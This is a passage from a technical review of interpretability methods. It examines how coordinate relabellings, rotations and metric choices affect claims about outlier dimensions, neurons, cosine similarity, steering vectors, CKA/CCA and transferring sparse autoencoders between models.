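The softmax seems to matter mainly at the first token. In longer runs with a single gain and the ordinary softmax, switching from Adam to OrthoAdam lowered the kurtosis at later positions from 141.5 to 20.2, but at the first token only from 514.9 to 446.4. Also switching to the modified softmax lowered it to 7.3 at later positions and 10.1 at the first token.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion but doesn't isolate the optimizer's effect at large scale. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Adam with Muon, which updates each weight matrix as a whole instead of entry by entry. Models tuned with Muon had lower activation kurtosis on four benchmarks and lost less accuracy from 4-bit compression on six of eight. The differences in activations were small, and on one benchmark the Muon model lost less accuracy even though its kurtosis was slightly higher.

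*Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) studies SOAP, an optimizer that rotates the gradient before scaling it. The paper proves that, for small steps, the main term in the expected growth of kurtosis is no greater under SOAP than under an optimizer like Adam. Its experiments use image compression models, so they are weak evidence of the effect's size in language models.

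The largest test used a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens with Outlier-Safe Pre-Training. The model degraded much less under 4-bit compression than a comparable model trained with Adam. But the method combines the Muon optimizer with a single normalization gain and an extra projection at the embedding. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) cautions that the optimizer's contribution still has to be separated from the architecture's.

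*S2D* (2026) goes further and treats outlier magnitudes as preventable artifacts of AdamW, a common variant of Adam. It cites work in which making Adam's scaling less adaptive reduced outliers. That reduction is good evidence that Adam contributes to outliers, but Kaul and colleagues' results with separate gains are evidence against Adam being the sole cause.

### What a privileged axis implies

Training favours the stored axes, so an analyst has some reason to look at them. In a model trained with Adam, coordinate 1037 may differ from a random direction in ways that help explain how training went or why compression fails. But the function the model computes doesn't require those axes. The models with built-in rotations performed equally well without any outliers in their residual streams.

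An unusually large coordinate also need not encode a concept. Kaul and colleagues suggest that the optimizer produces outlier coordinates and that they don't correspond to any meaningful feature of the input, because the same ones stand out for every text. If a coordinate's value never changed, it could carry no information about the text.

Deleting such a coordinate can still change the model's behaviour. In the earlier example with one coordinate of 70 and 4,095 coordinates of about 1, the root-mean-square size is 1.48. Setting the 70 to zero lowers the root-mean-square size to 1, so RMSNorm makes every other coordinate 48 per cent larger. A drop in accuracy after the deletion would show that the model relies on the coordinate's size, but not that the coordinate encodes French or anything else.

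A claim that dimension 1037 encodes French is therefore meaningful for a specific stored model, and anyone with the same weights can test it. To extend the claim to every equivalent version, the analyst has to treat the axis as a direction. This direction is (0, …, 1, …, 0) in the original and row 1037 of G after a rotation G, usually with nonzero entries everywhere. The activation's projection onto this direction is the same in both versions. To test whether the axis is also special, the analyst can fairly compare it with random directions in the same model. If many of those detect French equally well, the coordinate's number is of little interest.

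### Planted relabellings

Signed permutations keep coordinates separate but can change their positions and signs, so coordinate 17 in one version of a model can be minus coordinate 203 in another. To show how this affects published findings, Sweeney applied random signed permutations to the residual streams of several models and recorded each one. Sweeney then checked that the outputs were unchanged, recomputed the lists of important coordinates, and compared them with the originals before and after undoing the permutations.

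In four language models, the ten coordinates with the highest gradient times activation included none of the original ten. All ten matched after Sweeney mapped the indices back. The logits had changed by only about 0.00002. The ten largest coordinates of a direction linked to refusal in Llama-2 also all matched after mapping. For steering vectors in TinyLlama, the average overlap before mapping was between 0 and 0.05 out of 10. Two random sets of ten from 2,048 coordinates would share 10 × 10/2,048, or about 0.05, on average.

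A list based on gradient times activation can be mapped back without knowing the signs, because a sign flip cancels in the product, just as a rescaling does. Adding a value to a coordinate does require knowing the sign, because if the sign is flipped, a positive change in one version corresponds to a negative change in the other.

Sweeney measured the cost of ignoring signs with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that specialize a model for a task. An adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B classified the sentiment of film reviews with 0.945 accuracy. Sweeney moved it into a relabelled copy of the base model in three ways, and repeated the test with TinyLlama:

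| Model | Original adapter | No adapter | Copied unchanged | Reordered without signs | Reordered with signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.945 | 0.525 | 0.622 | 0.523 | 0.944 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.950 | 0.740 | 0.770 | 0.795 | 0.950 |

When the adapter was translated without the sign flips, it was useless on Qwen and kept only about a quarter of its benefit on TinyLlama. Suppose an adapter row (1, 2, 2, 1) is applied to the activation (2, 1, 1, 2), giving 8. If the relabelling flips the second and fourth coordinates, the activation becomes (2, −1, 1, −2). The correctly translated row, (1, −2, 2, −1), still gives 8, but the row without the flips gives 2 − 2 + 2 − 2 = 0. Each missed flip makes a weight wrong by twice its size, so the squared error is four times the squared weight. With half the signs flipped, the expected squared error is therefore twice the squared size of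 the whole update, which is worse than leaving the adapter out.

These results follow from Sweeney's theorem, so they mainly demonstrate it and test the software. They aren't evidence that models in circulation have randomly shuffled coordinates, and models fine-tuned from the same base model mostly keep its numbering. The test is still useful for auditing an analysis, because if a list does not return after mapping, the analysis has a bug or depends on something other than the model's function.

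#### Why sparse edits rule out other rotations

Some interventions change only a few coordinates. For example, setting coordinate 1 to zero turns (5, 1) into (0, 1). After a 45-degree rotation, the original activation is (2.83, 4.24) and the edited one should be (−0.71, 0.71). Setting either rotated coordinate to zero gives (0, 4.24) or (2.83, 0) instead. The equivalent edit subtracts the component along the diagonal, which changes both coordinates. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, the equivalent edit after a rotation will generally change all of them.

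Sweeney proves that signed permutations are the only rotations or reflections that turn every edit of this kind into another one. The transformation must turn the zeroing of any single coordinate into the zeroing of a single coordinate, which only a signed permutation does. An analyst can still transfer a sparse edit exactly to a rotated model, but the edit will no longer be sparse.

### MLP neurons have fixed axes

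Neurons inside an MLP layer differ from residual stream coordinates because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. For example, ReLU turns (3, −3) into (3, 0). If an analyst first rotates (3, −3) by 45 degrees, it becomes (4.24, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −3) instead of (3, 0). The architecture therefore fixes the neurons' axes, and an analyst can change only their order and, for some nonlinear functions, their scale or sign. Relabelling or rotating the residual stream doesn't change any neuron's activation.

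Fixed axes don't guarantee that each neuron has an understandable role. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things, but several papers from 2026 defend neurons as units of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as SAE features. According to *Literature Review*, a summary of the paper, they used the activations inside the MLP rather than its outputs. The choice matters because the outputs are vectors in the residual stream, where no comparable constraint fixes the axes.

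In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that neurons look muddled mostly because their roles extend to related cases. One neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be for the analyst to ignore it.

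*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), found that deleting the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the experts of one mixture-of-experts model raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent. The model's neurons are gated, and each one's activations can be rescaled without changing the model's output, so an equivalent version could have a different set of weakest activations and a different rise in loss. Activation percentiles computed within each neuron are safer, because rescaling by a positive factor preserves them.

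inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but their number grew about twentyfold. A complete explanation of one prediction may therefore get longer as models grow, even if each neuron in it is easy to describe.

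Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when the text is about who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. It does so when its activation is negative, by adding the opposite of its stored output vector. Because the neuron is gated, the sign of its activation is a convention, and what it adds to the stream doesn't depend on that convention.

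These findings don't make residual coordinates more interpretable. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the stream. Even if the neuron has a single clear function, this vector can have nonzero entries in every residual coordinate, and a rotation changes all of them without affecting that function. The fact that residual coordinates are arbitrary is also not an argument against studying neurons.

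Shone and Dunlap also report that neurons write in an "approximately fixed basis" across layers, meaning that a neuron's output vector keeps roughly the same meaning when they add it at a different layer. This is a finding about what the model learned, because the architecture makes all layers use the same coordinates without requiring a direction to keep its meaning from one layer to the next. The finding would still hold if the whole stream were rotated the same way at every layer, so it isn't evidence that dimension 1037 has a special role.

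## Measuring angles and similarity between directions

Describing a feature as a direction instead of a coordinate number makes the description independent of how the axes are labelled. Analysts usually compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. But the angle still depends on the metric, the rule for measuring length.

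The cosine between (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 0.71. If an analyst stretches the second axis by a factor of 10, the vectors become (1, 0) and (1, 10), and the cosine falls to 0.10. If the next layer has weights (2, 3), its outputs for the original vectors are 2 and 5, and dividing the second weight by 10 keeps those outputs the same after the stretch. Shrinking the second axis by a factor of 10 instead raises the cosine to 0.995. An analyst can choose an invertible matrix that gives two linearly independent vectors any cosine strictly between −1 and 1.

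A more general formula makes the metric explicit:

cos_M(u, v) = u M v^T / √(u M u^T · v M v^T)

Here M is a symmetric matrix for which u M u^T is positive for every nonzero u. The ordinary cosine sets M to the identity. Cain points out that taking ordinary cosines after a change of basis A is the same as using the metric AA^T before it. In the example, AA^T has diagonal entries 1 and 100 and gives the original vectors a cosine of 0.10. An analyst can also translate the original metric into the new coordinates, where its diagonal entries are 1 and 1/100, and get a cosine of 0.71 both before and after the change of basis. Cosines change only when the analyst uses the identity in both coordinate systems.

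### Where equivalent versions have different angles

Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve the cosine between any two directions, but stretching some axes more than others can change it. Equivalent versions of a network can differ by such unequal stretches inside attention heads and in ReLU or gated MLP layers, so cosines measured there depend on the normalization convention. Folding a normalization layer's gain into the weights that read its output also changes the cosines between those weight vectors.

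In the residual stream, the normalization layers rule out stretching some directions more than others, so the cosine between two residual vectors is the same in every equivalent version of the model, provided the analyst centres the vectors in LayerNorm models. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) describes hidden activations as determined only up to an invertible linear change. That is correct if the analyst can add compensating steps around the normalization layers, but the modified model is no longer a standard transformer with different weights.

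A shared outlier coordinate can make two otherwise unrelated vectors look similar, and rotating both vectors doesn't change their cosine. Suppose two residual vectors share the outlier coordinate of 70 from the earlier example, and their other 4,095 coordinates, each about 1 in size, are unrelated. Their cosine is about 4,900/8,995, or 0.54, almost entirely because of the outlier.

### How far cosines can move

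Cain measured the effect in the digit classifier mentioned earlier and in a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes. The convolutional network reached 68 per cent accuracy after five passes through its training data. Cain multiplied each network's hidden activations by an invertible matrix, with the usual compensation, and compared the cosines between the activations for pairs of images before and after.

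Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosines changed by 0.13 on average in the digit network and by 0.05 in the CIFAR-10 network. Cain also listed each image's ten nearest neighbours by cosine. The overlap between the old and new lists (shared neighbours divided by all distinct neighbours in the two lists) was about 0.72 in both networks. Two lists of ten with that overlap share between eight and nine entries, so about 16 per cent of the neighbours changed, rather than the 28 per cent Cain infers.

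The changes grew with the matrix's condition number, which is its largest stretch divided by its smallest. At a condition number of 1, the matrix was a rotation, so the cosines stayed the same. At 20, the cosines in the CIFAR-10 network changed by an average of 0.08, and 37 per cent of images had a different nearest neighbour.

Cain imposed these matrices on the networks, so the results don't show how much networks produced by ordinary training differ.

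### Embeddings trained on dot products

Some training objectives do not fix the scale of each coordinate. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies recommender models that give each user and item a vector and predict interest from their dot product. Analysts often reuse the item vectors to measure how similar two items are. In one common objective, the penalty against overfitting depends only on the product of the user and item matrices, so multiplying one coordinate by 10 in every user vector and dividing it by 10 in every item vector changes neither the predictions nor the penalty.

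For models with as many dimensions as items, Steck and colleagues derived one permitted scaling that gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly zero, and another that gives quite different cosines. They also trained 50-dimensional vectors on simulated data with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters. Three scalings of one solution produced visibly different patterns of item similarity.

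A second objective, which penalizes the user and item vectors separately, leaves only rotations free, so the cosines are unique. The researchers left open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning. They expected similar problems in deep networks, but analyzed and simulated only linear models.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) attributes the problem to the training objective and recommends keeping every item vector at length 1 during training. Contrastive models such as CLIP, which matches images with captions, already normalize their vectors before computing the loss. Normalizing after training doesn't help, because (1, 1) and (1, 10) still point in different directions after each is scaled to length 1.

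Bouhsine's proof that the unit-length constraint removes every unequal stretch has a gap. Suppose four items are at (±0.71, ±0.71). Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 moves them to (±0.87, ±0.50), which also have length 1. Applying the inverse change to the user vectors keeps the predictions the same, but the cosine between the items that started at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) rises from 0 to 0.5. The constraint does remove every unequal stretch when there are many items in sufficiently varied directions, because no such stretch then keeps all their lengths at 1.

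### Reading directions and writing directions

A steering vector is a writing direction and a linear probe is a reading direction, so they change in opposite ways, like the written vectors and reading weights of attention heads. Write the steering vector v as a row and the probe w as a column. When a rewriting turns the activation h into hA, they change as follows:

v → vA and w → A⁻¹w

Their dot product stays the same, because vAA⁻¹w = vw. It gives the amount by which adding the steering vector raises the probe's score.

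Suppose the steering vector and the probe are both (1, 1). Their dot product is 2 and their cosine is 1, which might suggest that the model writes and reads a concept along the same direction. Stretching the second axis by a factor of 10 turns the steering vector into (1, 10) and the probe into (1, 0.1). The dot product is still 2, but the cosine falls to 0.20.

Yao and colleagues accept cosines between probes and steering vectors in spaces like the residual stream, which can only be rotated or uniformly rescaled without changing what the network computes. Using the probe itself as a steering vector also requires a fixed scale. If an equivalent network's residual stream activations are ten times longer, its probe is ten times shorter, so adding the probe has one hundredth of the relative effect. Inference-Time Intervention, a steering method from 2023, avoids this by scaling the direction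 to length 1 and multiplying it by the standard deviation of the activations along it, which grows with the activations.

Retraining a probe in the new coordinates may not give the same result as converting the original probe to those coordinates. Probe training often penalises the squared size of the weights, which depends on the metric, so the penalty favours a different solution after an unequal stretch.

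Converting a probe w into a steering vector v requires a metric M. The conversion is v ∝ (M⁻¹w)^T, so adding the probe directly amounts to setting M to the identity. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call this a "type mismatch".

### Whitening and the causal inner product

An analyst can compute a metric from the activations themselves. Let Σ be their covariance matrix. Whitening sets M = Σ⁻¹, which has the same effect as stretching the space until the activations vary equally in every direction. A change of basis turns Σ into A^TΣA, so the inner product stays the same:

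(uA)(A^TΣA)⁻¹(vA)^T = uΣ⁻¹v^T

For example, if the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances 1 and 4, the whitened cosine between (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 0.89. Stretching the second axis by a factor of 10 raises its variance to 400 and turns (1, 1) into (1, 10), but the whitened cosine is still 0.89.

Whitened cosines depend on the inputs used to estimate Σ, because different texts or images give a different covariance. Whitening also makes low-variance directions count as much as high-variance ones. In Cain's digit network, the variances along the principal directions (the eigenvalues of Σ) ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretched the lowest-variance direction about 49 times as much as the highest-variance one. If the low-variance directions are mostly noise, they can dominate the whitened cosines.

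Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, base their metric on relations between concepts. They study the final vector and the unembedding. The training loss depends on these only through the softmax probabilities, which stay the same if all the unembedding vectors are multiplied by an invertible matrix and the final vectors are changed to compensate. Training therefore doesn't determine which inner product to use.

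The causal inner product makes the directions of two concepts perpendicular if the concepts can vary independently. Language and gender can vary independently, for example, because English has "king" and "queen" and French has "roi" and "reine". Under further assumptions, such an inner product turns each concept's reading direction into its writing direction, which would let an analyst build steering vectors from word pairs.

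To compute the metric, Park, Choe and Veitch assume that independent concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. For example, a random word's language should be almost unrelated to its gender. This gives M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, where γ is the unembedding vector of a random word, so the method whitens the vocabulary. Requiring independent concepts to be perpendicular imposes only d(d − 1)/2 constraints on the d(d + 1)/2 free entries of M, which leaves d positive numbers undetermined. The researchers had no principle for choosing these numbers and set them all to 1.

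*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a word refers to an animal. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues) objects that the perpendicular directions and regular shapes reported in this work also appear in random controls. The LessWrong version says the patterns occur "practically everywhere, even at places they should not".

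Basic algebra supports much of this objection. After whitening, the vocabulary vectors have an average squared component of 1 along any unit direction and an average squared length of d. A word's vector therefore typically has a cosine of about 1/√d with any fixed direction, or 0.016 for d = 4,096, regardless of what the direction means. Near-perpendicularity also produces regular shapes, since three nearly perpendicular vectors of equal length form the corners of a nearly equilateral triangle.

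Whitening can also produce the larger cosines expected between related concepts, even for unrelated words. The concepts English-to-French and English-to-Russian can't vary independently, so their directions need not be perpendicular. But if the vectors for three unrelated words are perpendicular and equally long, the differences between the first word and each of the other two have a cosine of 0.5 because they share a word. Analysts who use whitened angles as evidence about concepts should therefore compare them with angles from random words arranged in the same way.

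### A metric from the model's predictions

An analyst can also measure a direction by how much it changes the model's predictions. Let p be the next-token probabilities, and suppose an intervention changes the logits by Δz, giving new probabilities p′. The KL divergence, a measure of how far p′ is from p, is:

KL(p‖p′) = Σ_t p_t log(p_t/p′_t) = log(Σ_t p_t e^(Δz_t)) − Σ_t p_t Δz_t

For small changes, the first term on the right is approximately the mean of Δz plus half its variance, both weighted by p. The second term subtracts the mean, leaving KL(p‖p′) ≈ ½ Var_p(Δz).

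To apply this at a hidden layer, let J hold the derivatives of the final vector with respect to the activation, and let U be the unembedding matrix. Adding a small vector u to the activation changes the logits by about uJU. Substituting this gives:

KL ≈ ½ u F u^T, where F = J U (diag(p) − p^T p) U^T J^T

The corresponding matrix for the output distribution is the Fisher information, so F is the Fisher metric pulled back to the hidden layer. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) derives it for steering at intermediate layers.

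The inner product uFv^T is the covariance, weighted by p, between the logit changes that u and v produce. Rewriting the network doesn't affect those logit changes, so the inner product stays the same. In symbols, F becomes A⁻¹FA⁻ᵀ, and its extra factors cancel those in uA and vA.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the first coordinate adds only to the first logit and the second only to the second logit. The direction (1, 0) then changes the logits by (1, 0, 0), and (1, 1) changes them by (1, 1, 0). Under the token probabilities, these changes have variances of 0.25 and 0.1875 and a covariance of 0.125, so their cosine is 0.58. Stretching the second axis by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 leaves the logit changes, and therefore the cosine, the same.

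Picozzi tested the approximation with small interventions on 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt across 11 models. The measured KL divergence was between 0.948 and 1.224 times the predicted value, with a median ratio of 1.000. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found that F was far from the ordinary metric at every layer they studied. F's effective rank, roughly the number of directions that matter for the model's prediction, was between 2 and 17 per cent of the stream's 768 dimensions.

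Most directions therefore have a length close to zero under F. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) compared changes of equal ordinary length in sensitive directions and in directions that barely affect the prediction. At almost every layer, changes in the sensitive directions affected the output by orders of magnitude more. If a direction has no effect on the logits, its length under F is zero, so its cosine with any other direction is undefined.

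F also changes with the prompt and with the prediction being measured. A direction that affects only a word much later in the text can have zero length in the metric for the next token. Averaging F over many prompts and positions gives a more stable metric, but the analyst has to choose which texts to include.

Using F to convert a probe into a steering vector requires inverting F, but the inverse is numerically unstable or doesn't exist. The usual remedy is to add a small multiple of the identity, αI, but this makes the result depend on coordinates again. In Picozzi's test, steering directions matched across rewritten versions to within 10⁻¹² when the added matrix was converted to each version's coordinates, but changed substantially when it was reset to the identity in each version.

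Wang and colleagues measured how much the choice of metric matters when steering verbs towards the third person, the progressive or the past tense. They compared their method with a copy that replaced F with the identity. When both methods changed the target form equally, the copy disturbed unrelated predictions more, by a median factor of 1.30 in GPT-2 small. At early and middle layers, the factors were 1.79 in Llama-3-8B and 2.45 in Qwen3-8B, but the difference was no longer significant at the deepest layers tested in those two models. All the concepts were verb forms, so the size of the benefit for a concept like honesty is unknown.

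### Comparing whole sets of activations

To compare two layers or networks, an analyst can run both on the same n inputs and collect the activations in matrices X and Y, with one row per input and each column centred. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sums of X's columns and of Y's columns that correlate most strongly, then repeats this for further, uncorrelated sums. It ignores any invertible linear change to either matrix. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares the dot products between inputs:

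CKA = ‖X^T Y‖² / (‖X^T X‖ · ‖Y^T Y‖)

Rotating or uniformly rescaling a representation doesn't change its CKA with another, but stretching some directions more than others can. Suppose X has four rows, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and Y is X with its second column multiplied by 10. Every canonical correlation between X and Y is 1, but their CKA is 0.71.

The table, which partly follows an audit by Yao and colleagues, shows how common measures respond when an analyst rewrites one set of coordinates and recomputes the measure:

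| Measure | Rotation | Change of overall size | Unequal stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product of a probe and a steering vector | Same | Same | Same |
| Cosine under whitening or the output metric | Same | Same | Same |
| CCA | Same | Same | Same |
| Ordinary cosine | Same | Same | Changes |
| Linear CKA | Same | Same | Changes |
| Length or distance | Same | Changes | Changes |

CCA's broad invariance makes it uninformative on small samples. If each network has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, CCA generally gives any two networks a perfect score. With 4,096 dimensions and 2,000 prompts, for example, even a trained and an untrained network would get a perfect score. SVCCA first reduces the number of dimensions by discarding those with little variance. But stretching dimensions by different amounts can change which ones have little variance, so SVCCA isn't invariant to such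 stretching.

CKA is the better choice for residual streams, because equivalent versions of a model's residual stream differ only in ways that don't affect CKA. For LayerNorm models, this holds only if the analyst first centres the vectors. For queries, keys or values, CCA is safer, provided there are many more inputs than dimensions.

Analysts can also avoid internal coordinates by comparing outputs. Picozzi gave ten models the same contexts, measured the distances between each model's next-token distributions across those contexts, and checked whether pairs of models ranked the distances alike. The average rank correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.62 for cosine distances between middle-layer activations. The output comparison is unaffected by any change of internal coordinates that preserves a model's outputs, but two models can make similar predictions through different internal computations.

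Networks that compute the same function may not match even under a similarity measure that ignores every linear change. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four ReLU neurons that encode a direction on a circle. The neurons' preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and the whole set can start at any angle φ. A linear readout can recover the input exactly for every φ, so the complete network always computes the same function.

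The researchers compared the neurons' responses to inputs at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. When φ is 0, each input activates one neuron, and the responses to any two inputs have a dot product of 0. When φ is 45 degrees, each input activates two neurons at 0.71 each, and the responses to neighbouring inputs have a dot product of 0.5. Linear CKA between the two versions is 0.82 on these inputs. CCA doesn't remove the difference between the versions on the full circle, because their neurons switch on and off at different angles and no linear map can move those switching points.

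The choice of φ is irrelevant only if the task treats all directions alike. If the network had to recognize upright images, for example, the starting angle could matter. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also found the effect in networks trained to encode images, where the symmetry was not explicit in the pixels. During training, stochastic gradient descent could make the neurons' preferred inputs drift, which changed the similarity matrices. So a change in a similarity matrix between two training checkpoints doesn't by itself show that the network has learned to compute something new.

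## Carrying features and steering vectors between models

CKA and CCA measure how similar two sets of activations are, but using one model's steering vector or SAE in another model requires a map that translates vectors from one residual stream to the other. Fitting a map also helps explain why two models disagree, because any difference that a permitted change of coordinates removes was only a difference in coordinates.

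### Fitting and testing a map

The analyst runs both models on the same text and collects the residual vectors in two matrices, A for the source model and B for the target. Each matrix has one row per token, and each column is centred. The models need the same tokenizer, or the rows won't correspond. The analyst then chooses a family of maps and finds the member M that brings AM closest to B.

| Family | What M can do | Continuous parameters for d = 512 |
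|---|---|---|
| Identity | Nothing | 0 |
| Permutation | Reorder coordinates | 0 |
| Signed permutation | Reorder coordinates and flip signs | 0 |
| Rotation or reflection | Mix coordinates, preserving lengths and angles | 130,816 |
| General linear map | Mix and stretch coordinates | 262,144 |

Each family contains the ones above it, so the fit to the same text can only improve further down the table. The real test uses activations A′ and B′ from new text:

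R² = 1 − ‖B′ − A′M‖² / ‖B′‖²

A perfect map scores 1, and predicting the mean for every token scores 0. If the models are equivalent versions of one network, a rotation (or a signed permutation, if the gains are explicit) fits exactly. A good fit from a general linear map shows only that one model's activations predict the other's.

The best rotation has an exact formula, the orthogonal Procrustes solution. A rotation R doesn't change the size of A, so the squared error is:

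‖AR − B‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 tr(R^T A^T B)

Minimizing the error therefore means maximizing the trace. If A^T B has the singular value decomposition U S V^T, the trace is the sum of the singular values, each multiplied by a diagonal entry of V^T R^T U. No entry of that matrix can exceed 1, and the diagonal entries all equal 1 when R = UV^T.

For example, suppose we skip the centring, and the source vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 1) and the target vectors are (0, 2) and (−1, 0). The rows of A^T B are (0, 4) and (−1, 0), and its singular values are 4 and 1. The formula drops the singular values, leaving a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). This matrix is a quarter turn that sends each source vector to its target.

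For signed permutations, Sweeney correlates every source coordinate with every target coordinate and uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the largest total absolute correlation. On three models with planted relabellings, matching by absolute correlation recovered all of the pairs, while signed correlation recovered only about half.

A fitted matrix M maps a steering vector v in the source model to vM in the target. To use the source model's SAE on the target, the analyst can convert the target's activations to source coordinates with M⁻¹, run the SAE, and convert its reconstruction back with M.

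### One rotation between random seeds

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested transfer between models that differed only in their random seed. Some were toy transformers with 104,000 parameters, trained to track nested brackets. The others were nine public versions of Pythia-70m, a small language model.

An SAE trained on one Pythia model and applied unchanged to the others did worse than predicting the mean in most layers. Its average explained variance (the R² of its reconstruction) fell as low as −2.11. After McCann fitted a rotation for each pair of models at each layer, the same SAE explained 0.85 to 0.99 of the variance. In the toy models, rotation brought the SAE to within 0.025 of its score on the model it was trained on.

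McCann concluded that the seeds compute the same function in randomly rotated coordinates. For a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the distance ‖R − I‖ should be about √(2 × 512) = 32.00, and the fitted rotations averaged 31.99. Their eigenvalues were also spread around the unit circle like those of random rotations.

McCann also trained a separate SAE on each model and matched the SAEs' decoder vectors. In the middle layers of Pythia, the best matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93.

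### Why the decoders match too well

Nearly identical decoders are hard to reconcile with a random rotation. A decoder reconstructs the activations, so its vectors should rotate when the activations do. In 512 dimensions, a randomly rotated vector typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with its original direction. Even the best match among 4,096 unrelated dictionary vectors would have a cosine of about 0.16.

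McCann proposes that the decoders align while the encoder reads from a rotated frame, but this doesn't explain how an unrotated decoder could reconstruct rotated activations. It could do so if the rotation mapped the dictionary onto itself, for instance by reordering the axes when every feature lies on an axis. McCann's measurements are evidence against this, since the fitted rotations were almost as far from the nearest permutation (29.6) as from the identity.

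Two SAEs often learn different features even when they are trained on the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the SAE's random seed. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder both paired it with the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of them, and two larger ones on Llama 3.1 8B shared about 30 per cent. ReLU SAEs, the kind McCann used, shared a larger proportion of their features than the TopK SAEs behind these figures, but no choice of SAE design removes the geometric problem.

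A shared initialization could explain the matching decoders. Suppose two SAEs start from the same random decoder, and training moves each vector in an unrelated direction until its cosine with its starting point is 0.96. Trained vectors that started from the same point will then have a cosine of about 0.96² = 0.92 with each other, whatever the models have in common. McCann doesn't say whether the SAEs used the same seed.

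Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They think the shared seed probably explains why another group could match features across layers.

SAEs can also work well while staying close to their random initialization. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, forced each decoder vector to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its initial value. This reduced explained variance by only about 6 per cent and left automatic interpretability scores about the same. A similar baseline would show how much of McCann's decoder agreement comes from the models.

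McCann's SAEs were also trained and evaluated on only 65,536 tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million and 500 million tokens from the same model. Under a criterion like Paulo and Belrose's, only 28 per cent of features matched for a ReLU design and 2 per cent for another. It would be surprising if SAEs trained on different models, with far less data, truly agreed better.

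Two of the three matched feature pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list as examples have the same index in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507), which would almost never happen unless the SAEs had started from the same weights. If McCann's matched features also mostly share an index, shared initialization is the likely cause of the matches. Retraining the SAEs from different seeds would show whether it is.

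### What the recovered variance shows

The randomness of the fitted rotations is weak evidence that the models are rotated copies. If two sets of activations had nothing in common, A^T B would be mostly noise, and the Procrustes formula would still return a roughly random rotation. McCann's result still shows that the seeds have almost no directions in common before alignment. Since ‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R), the average trace was about 0.3, and each direction that R left in place would have added 1 to the trace.

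The formula also drops the singular values, so a direction with almost no variance counts as much in R as one with most of the variance. Explained variance, by contrast, depends mainly on the directions with the most variance. Suppose the first token in each 256-token sequence has a centred vector 50 times as long as the others. Those first tokens then account for 91 per cent of the total variance, and a map that predicts them accurately will score well even if it fails on ordinary text.

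A noise baseline in the toy models shows that good reconstruction can reveal little about features. McCann gave the SAE random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and it explained 0.94 to 0.98 of their variance. For the rotated activations, it explained 0.976 to 0.990, so a rotation that only aligned the main directions of variance might have done nearly as well.

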